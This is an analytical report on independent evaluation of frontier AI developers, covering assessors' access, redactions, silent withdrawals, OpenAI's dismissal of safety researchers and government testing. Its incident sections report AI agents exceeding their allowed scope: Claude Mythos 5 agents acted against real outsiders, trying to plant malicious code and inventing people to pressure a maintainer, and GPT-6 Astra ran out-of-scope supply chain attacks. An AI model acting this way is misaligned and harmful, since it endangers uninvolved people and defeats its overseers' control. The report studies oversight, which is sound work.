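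METR's task is also narrower than the one it proposed. In October it outlined a broad survey of misalignment in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed assessment was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

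Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the assessors' announcements support most of the article's factual points. The terms can reasonably differ, because a review of test quality needs different evidence from a search for misbehaviour during training. The larger problem is that none of the four agreements gives an assessor the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap Mowshowitz pointed out.

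Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, says he watched outside evaluators negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, but his account fits the terms that emerged a few weeks later. Mowshowitz also worried that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to outsiders.

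OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio quoted Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, as saying that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That description is fair, because checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run are valuable evidence that outsiders rarely see. But deep access to selected material differs from the employee-like access that Altman promised.

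Anthropic came closer to keeping its pledge, but only with METR. Transluce has a stronger right to publish than SecureBio because it has editorial control over its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on internal-only results. Evaluators also couldn't always disclose what they had been allowed to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

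### How much six people can cover

Even with unlimited access, a small team could not read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread.

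To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. This is a reason for caution about a suggestion by Brundage and colleagues that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see, because an auditor who can't read the original has little chance of catching a bad summary.

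A small team can still learn a lot by sampling. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 1% of its work sessions. An evaluator who reads 300 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If the agent misbehaves in only one session in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%. A team of six can therefore check whether a problem is common, but could easily miss a rare one, which could be the most serious.

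The calculation also assumes that the evaluator picks the sample. If the developer picks the 300 sessions, even a common problem might not appear. For a small team, the right to search all the records may therefore be more useful than a large set of documents the developer selects. By that measure, METR's terms at Anthropic are better than Transluce's at OpenAI, where Transluce will review only selected tests.

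More staff would help, and Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. But few people have the right skills, and a larger team increases the risk of leaks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded evaluations are especially hard to repeat because another team can't check the findings unless the developer gives it access too.

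### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can repeat a test of a public product, provided they know what they are testing. In June 2026, researchers complained that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had undisclosed safeguards that made its failures on their tests impossible to interpret.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 cybersecurity tasks and it fails 40 of them. If the model wasn't good enough to complete those 40, its score of 60 is a fair measure of its ability. But if a hidden safeguard caused 30 of the failures, the model might be able to complete 90 of the tasks. The second explanation would suggest a more dangerous model, but the researcher can't tell which explanation is correct. Open refusals are much less of a problem because the researcher can count them separately.

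Hidden safeguards can also make comparisons between models misleading. A new version might score lower than the old one because it is less capable or because its developer has added safeguards, and a researcher who doesn't know about the safeguards may wrongly report a decline in ability.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details of a safeguard secret, since a full description could help an attacker. They could still tell researchers which kinds of task the safeguard affects, or mark each answer it has changed, without explaining how it works. Marking answers would also give attackers some information, so a developer might show the marks only to researchers whose identity it has checked. This would make the research more reliable, but testers who had worked uninvited would then need the developer's permission.

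Uninvited researchers also face the legal risks that led to the 2024 open letter asking for a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. A developer could promise not to close a researcher's account or sue over such work, but only lawmakers could protect the researcher from prosecution or from lawsuits by other people.

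Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody is legally responsible. For example, a safe harbour might protect a researcher who found that a chatbot revealed private data, stopped after confirming the fault and told the company, but it shouldn't protect someone who used the fault to copy thousands of customers' records, even if they claimed it was research.

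If the developer decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, it could deny protection to the critics who most need it. Strict professional standards could also exclude students, journalists and independent researchers, who are among the people most likely to test a product without an invitation. A law could reduce both problems by defining a few simple duties, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting serious flaws promptly, and by letting a court settle disputes.

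A safe harbour would make it safer to investigate and criticise a public product, but it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, training data or internal records.

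## What evaluators may publish

An evaluator's findings from inside a developer help the public only if they are published. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 times to get a model's help with a cyberattack, succeeds 12 times, and writes in her notes that the safeguard fails far too often. There are at least five ways the public could get a weaker version of this finding, or none at all.

| What happens | Effect on the finding | What readers would notice |
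| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer writes the summary | Its staff may call the failures minor or leave them out | Nothing, unless the evaluator also publishes |
| The developer refuses approval | The report never appears | Nothing, unless they knew about the work |
| The developer redacts a passage | The figure of 12 in 40 disappears, though the conclusion may remain | A gap, if the evaluator marks it |
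| The developer withdraws | Everything about that developer disappears | Nothing, if it can leave silently |
| The evaluator softens a sentence | "Fails far too often" becomes "could be more reliable" | Nothing, unless the evaluator admits it |

### When the developer writes the summary

According to the Future of Life Institute, the external testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the company their analyses, raw data and test materials. Company staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

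The company has a reasonable case for rating severity itself, because testers may mean different things by "severe" and one team using one scale can make their results comparable. But the severity rating is often the judgement that matters most. A tester who knows how attackers work might consider the 12 failures serious, while a company expert might consider them minor because similar advice is easy to find online. Readers would see only the company's rating, wouldn't know that anyone had disagreed, and couldn't ask the testers, who are unnamed.

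Anthropic and OpenAI also summarise outside findings in their own words. OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in its summary before release, but it makes the final decision about what goes into the system card. Outside evaluators for both companies can publish their own account after the company reviews it, whereas the Institute lists no right to publish for Google DeepMind's testers. METR published its full report on GPT-5 this way, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's summary.

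### Approval and delay

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. METR explained that the review process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to let developers redact passages but not block publication.

Anthropic didn't use its veto. It had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people who knew about the review would have noticed if no report appeared. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because an evaluator who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no evidence that METR did so here.

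A developer can also ask for time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. OpenAI included this in its September 2026 principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the November announcement of its four assessors, also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers often accept such delays, since publishing a way around a safeguard before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. They usually set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has acted. Without a deadline, a developer could hold up a report by leaving the problem unfixed.

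### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The work went through four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to internal models and non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have details removed or made anonymous.
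4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as notice, but made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. In the report, METR judged small rogue deployments plausible. It published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the period it covered.

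METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the Frontier Risk Report pilot as the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. The Frontier Risk Report itself cautions that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both descriptions can be true, because earlier assessments gave evaluators even less access and freedom.

METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It removed several interesting details without marking each removal. Because these details supported METR's main claims, their absence gives no reason to think the claims were wrong, but readers had less evidence than METR did for checking them.

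METR also admitted that it had challenged relatively few redactions because it wanted to protect its relationships with the companies. It left out unflattering claims only when it couldn't solidly defend them.

A careful author might cut such claims anyway, but the company often holds the evidence that would make them defensible. Suppose an evaluator suspects that staff routinely ignore a monitor's alarms. If the company won't release the records of how staff responded, the evaluator may have to drop the claim even if it is true.

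METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so its compromises are evidence that a relationship can influence a report even without a fee. METR says it stands by its conclusions. Readers know about the compromises only because METR disclosed them, and an evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would look more independent.

### The silent exit

Any company in METR's pilot could withdraw without METR telling the public, until the company approved some of its non-public information for the report. This right was called a silent exit. The report names four companies, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left.

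If companies with bad results are more likely to leave an assessment, those that remain will look better than the industry. Suppose five companies take part, and their monitoring systems catch 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40% of test cases. The average is 74%, but it rises to 82.5% if the last company leaves. The published report would be accurate about every company in it but misleading about the industry.

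The right to leave also gives companies bargaining power. They still had that right when they began negotiating over what METR could disclose, so an evaluator that pushed too hard to include an embarrassing detail risked being unable to publish anything it had learned about that company.

METR can't solve this problem by announcing when nobody has left. If it did so after one assessment and said nothing after the next, people would conclude that a company had withdrawn. In a description of its confidentiality measures, METR likewise warns its staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. METR also tells only the researchers directly involved which developer has given it an unreleased model, and it gives each such model a codename such as "playful-panda". Outsiders would therefore have little chance of detecting a withdrawal for themselves.

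A better solution is to publish the list of participants at the start. A company could still leave, but it would have to explain why. Some companies might then refuse to join. This was a serious concern for a first pilot that asked four competitors to share secrets under terms nobody had tried before, and METR may have been right to let them leave silently in return for taking part. The case for silent exits weakens as assessments become routine and companies learn what to expect. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the public should learn.

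An evaluator could also publish only the number of companies that started the evaluation. Readers would at least know that a company had left, but there are so few frontier developers that they might guess which one.

### How to report a redaction without revealing it

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report shows how an evaluator can assess a redaction without disclosing what the developer removed. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages that it removed from the public version. METR considered four questions:

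- What kind of information did Anthropic redact, and how much?
- Were Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Did any of the missing information matter to METR's main disagreements with the report?

Anthropic said it made four of the redactions for "intellectual property protection". METR generally accepted this label, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic redacted the fifth passage for "public safety reasons". METR thought this label should also have mentioned operational security.

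METR judged that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

None of this reveals to a rival or an attacker what the passages contained, but it gives the public good reason to worry less about them. Readers still have to trust METR. It corrected the labels and thought one redaction went too far, which suggests that it didn't simply accept whatever Anthropic proposed.

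METR took a similar approach to its own text. After Anthropic's publication review, METR reworded a minor criticism of one of Anthropic's arguments to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It kept its conclusion that the changes were plausibly too significant for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one. METR disclosed the rewording and said that the missing information was not essential to any of its major conclusions.

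The review also lists, in an appendix, criticisms that METR withdrew. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's argument relied too heavily on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might also produce them. Someone who read only the final assessment might have thought that Anthropic's original case was stronger than it was.

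METR assessed the passages that Anthropic had redacted, but not whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared privately. This limit is important because a developer can also withhold a fact by leaving it out of the report, which leaves no redaction to check.

In a shorter statement for the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR calls a statement with reservations "qualified", much like a financial auditor's qualified opinion on accounts that are sound except in some respect. The shorter statement is easy to understand, but it doesn't include how many passages the companies removed or why.

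Evaluators can also use a redaction statement to caution readers, as METR did in its later report on Anthropic's research speed, where redactions covered most of the report's best evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators may never learn of a problem if employees are afraid to talk to them. This concern became more urgent in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

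OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

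The researchers believe that these reasons were a pretext. Each described a different explanation for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
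- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their open letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, she says, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. The letter says that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive.

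In the letter, the three researchers also say they coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They deny being the source of a news article about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* relayed a later report by another publication, which it didn't name. According to that report, while investigating a leak, OpenAI asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats on the messaging app Signal had disappearing messages. Such messages could hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely. Korbak said OpenAI had accused him of dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

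The two accounts partly overlap. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but used a channel that OpenAI prohibited. OpenAI could also have found a real violation and punished it more harshly because the researchers were outspoken. OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders determine what happened. METR may know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR, which is consistent with its confidentiality policy that staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information.

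Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what was and wasn't allowed. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may decide to avoid evaluators altogether. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". So far, the evidence for this effect comes mainly from the three researchers, who say former colleagues have told them they are afraid to speak.

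The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. But according to Mowshowitz, all three consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving all employees a written rule about what they can tell an evaluator and through which channels. This would protect its secrets and the employees who follow the rule.

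### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to keep some of evaluators' findings out of public reports. If an evaluator discovers a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon, publishing its exact wording would let anyone use it until the developer fixed the problem. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details, such as ways to defeat safeguards and datasets about weapons or hacking.

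Withholding test questions also keeps the test useful. If the questions become public, a later model may learn the answers during training and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. For the same reason, evaluators may need to hide their questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. Google DeepMind and xAI offer a simpler protection. They told the Future of Life Institute that they don't log or keep testers' inputs or the model's answers, although Google DeepMind's testers share some of them by agreement.

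Trade secrets are a legitimate concern because competitors read public reports. A sentence about how much larger one training run was than the last could help a rival decide where to spend its money. But METR's comment on the redaction that contained no intellectual property suggests that developers can apply this justification too broadly. A developer's reasons for secrecy are more credible when an outsider has checked them against the redacted passage.

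Evaluators also need to protect customer data, because people may give a chatbot medical details, private messages or their employer's code without having agreed to appear in a safety report. An evaluator can often do this by reporting only how often something happened, for example in 30 of 10,000 conversations, without quoting any of them. But an example may contain enough unusual details to identify someone even without a name.

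Confidentiality can also make people more candid. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked Anthropic to clarify or expand on more than two dozen points. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR was later able to publish both facts. Anthropic's staff might have answered more cautiously, or passed the questions to lawyers, if they had expected every reply to become public.

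It is hard to know how much confidentiality this candour requires, because nobody can observe what the same employees would have said under different terms. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in earlier work. This suggests companies will sometimes share more even when they have less control over the final report. But the companies still controlled their own secrets and could withdraw silently, so the case doesn't show they would have been as open without those protections.

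These are good arguments for withholding evidence, but they seldom justify withholding an unfavourable conclusion or hiding the fact that something was left out. For example, an evaluator can report that a safeguard failed without revealing its design.

### What a minimum public statement should contain

Some of OpenAI's assessors have already secured the right to explain the limits of their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot. Transluce will also document its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard.

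A reader needs at least the following information, which an evaluator could usually provide on one page:

- **Scope:** the question, the models or practices examined, the dates and the general method.
- **Money and ties:** who asked for the work, who paid for it, and any other relationship between the evaluator and the developer.
- **Access:** what the evaluator received, what it asked for and didn't get, and how this limited its conclusions.
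- **Control of the text:** who wrote the summary, and whether the developer could review, delay, redact or veto it.
- **Redactions:** how many there were, the general reason for each, whether the evaluator agreed, and whether any affected the conclusions.
- **Participation:** how many developers started the assessment and how many finished.
- **Conclusion:** the evaluator's own answer to the question, how confident it is, and any serious disagreement with the developer.

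The evaluator should also disclose whether concern for its relationship with the developer influenced the report, as METR did. This disclosure is the hardest part of the statement to enforce, because only the evaluator knows what it chose to leave out. The evaluator and developer should agree on the rest of the statement before work begins, when neither knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

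Developers may object that a list of refused requests would make them look guilty even when they had a good reason to refuse. The list could give each reason in general terms, such as customer privacy or legal privilege, and the evaluator could say whether the refusal seemed reasonable.

In reporting on the 40 attempts at a cyberattack, the evaluator could state that the developer paid her, gave her two weeks with the model and, citing privacy, refused her request for records of real misuse. She could add that the developer removed two passages for security reasons, and that she agreed with one redaction but not the other, which removed the number of successful attacks. Even without that number, she could tell the public that the safeguard failed far too often.

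## Testing by governments, universities and civil society

Government institutes, universities and nonprofits mostly choose their own questions, and their salaries don't come from developers. Most still need a developer's permission to see more than the public product. They also depend on ministers, funders or supporters, who can influence what they test and publish.

### Three government bodies

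UK AISI belongs to the British government's science department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission and the only one of the three with legal power over developers.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | EU AI Act |
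| Budget | UK science department | US Commerce Department, through NIST | EU budget |
| Main risks | Weapons, hacking, autonomous AI, weak safeguards, effects on people | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Systemic risks from general-purpose models |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Fine |
| Publication | Its own reports on selected tests, and summaries in system cards | Its own reports on selected models, and developers' accounts | Within confidentiality rules |

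UK AISI said in 2024 that it looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government had special expertise and nobody else was doing the work. It also said the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a model as safe. A developer that cites UK AISI's tests as proof of safety therefore claims more than UK AISI does.

CAISI's agreements can change when its political instructions change. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary.

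The EU AI Office can evaluate a model without an agreement with its developer. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission do this if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand technical access, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and no published evaluation under them is known. They apply to models on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

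Australia plans to require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Britain has made no such commitment. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new security plans in October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

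### Faults that OpenAI fixed

Voluntary testing can still improve a product. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but it then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

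UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025 the two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave it models without some of their protections and prototypes of the safeguards, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the faults would have been much harder for them to find. UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

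Most of the public detail about these two projects comes from OpenAI. NIST and UK AISI both mentioned the work on their sites but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the specific improvements. OpenAI's account is credible on the main point, since few companies would invent an attack that defeated their own product. But developers have more reason to publicise faults they fixed quickly than faults they decided not to fix, so these examples can't show how often government testers' advice leads to fixes.

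### Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered a danger it hadn't set out to test for. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents attempt hacking challenges. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

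In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

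Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with such actions involved Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 it took part in. That rate is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

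The test also had faults. In some runs, UK AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

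UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It had published an account of the incident, including its own mistakes, by 6 August, when Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) appeared. Anthropic was reviewing four other incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. That review did not include the British case, which Anthropic also planned to assess. Without UK AISI's disclosure, the public might have learned about the incident much later, if at all.

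UK AISI also said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. This was a sensible step, but UK AISI was choosing its own reviewer, as developers do. Publicly owned evaluators still need outside checks, especially when their experiments can endanger people who never agreed to take part.

### GPT-6 Astra and its authorised limits

After the summer's incidents, UK AISI built a simulation to see whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave similarly. It ran the tests before Astra's public release, with the hacking filters off. Astra completed a supply chain attack, an attack on a target through software it depends on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the task's permitted scope. When UK AISI made the limits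 more explicit, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right, because a model might respect its limits more often in ordinary work and still break them on a very hard hacking task. The rates also depend on skill, since a weaker model may be just as willing to attempt an attack but fail. Astra's higher rate therefore doesn't prove that it was more inclined to disobey.

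Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argued in Transformer that the near disappearance of specific kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's own tests looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI removing particular problems but leaving their cause in place. UK AISI's result is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

The simulation had two important weaknesses. Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation, which could have made it either more careful or more reckless. It also often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor would probably have said no, so the result is stronger evidence about unsupervised agents than about agents whose requests a person reads.

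On 1 December UK AISI published a different test of Astra, which measured only ability. The task was to take control of the research section of a fictional company's well-defended network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

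Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. The test therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and if it had the same advantages, the results are good evidence of rapid progress.

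UK AISI worked on the test with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which used the results to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The warning was useful to everyone who runs a network, as well as to OpenAI.

UK AISI also publishes reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced UK AISI's first trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. According to the announcement, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although they found some way past the safeguards of every system.

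### Political direction and national interest

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration turned it into CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to the US Department of Commerce. An executive order in September 2026 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI changed its name again after the order.

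CAISI's current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, gives it several jobs that could conflict. CAISI evaluates American models for "demonstrable risks" to national security and is also industry's main point of contact in government. It must also help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

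CAISI is supposed to guard against foreign restrictions on American models that it considers unnecessary, which gives it a reason to avoid publicizing unfavorable findings about American companies. For example, if CAISI found that an American model could help novices make a chemical weapon, publishing the result might lead foreign regulators to restrict the model. There is no public evidence that CAISI has hidden such a finding, and its work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it looks for faults in American products.

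CAISI's mission requires it to examine "adversary" AI systems for backdoors, other hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence, but includes no matching instruction for American systems. A hidden fault in an American model could do just as much damage, and a foreign customer would have good reason to want someone else to look for it.

Joint work can make such findings more credible. CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This conclusion suits American companies, but a British institute has less reason to favour them. Those companies may have been less pleased by UK AISI's report that recent open models, which anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

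Britain has no frontier developer of its own, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet. This reduces the pressure on UK AISI to protect a national champion, but makes it depend on foreign companies and their government. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, UK AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

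The extent of the interruption is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes it as a block on all testing bodies outside the US, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October Narayan said UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI could lose its access again even if every developer wanted to keep providing it.

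British ministers set priorities too. When they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept a fairly broad programme, including research on how persuasive AI is and whether chatbots misinform voters. But the ministers' decision put unfair treatment by AI systems, such as biased hiring tools, outside its main task.

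Narayan's announcement in October didn't name every model being tested. Outsiders can't know that a result exists, or ask why it is missing, unless UK AISI or the developer discloses the test. CAISI's mission statement covers only unclassified evaluations, though CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies on testing. Some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, but it makes political interference harder to detect.

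### A university test of AI researchers

University researchers can independently study the topics that AI developers favour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

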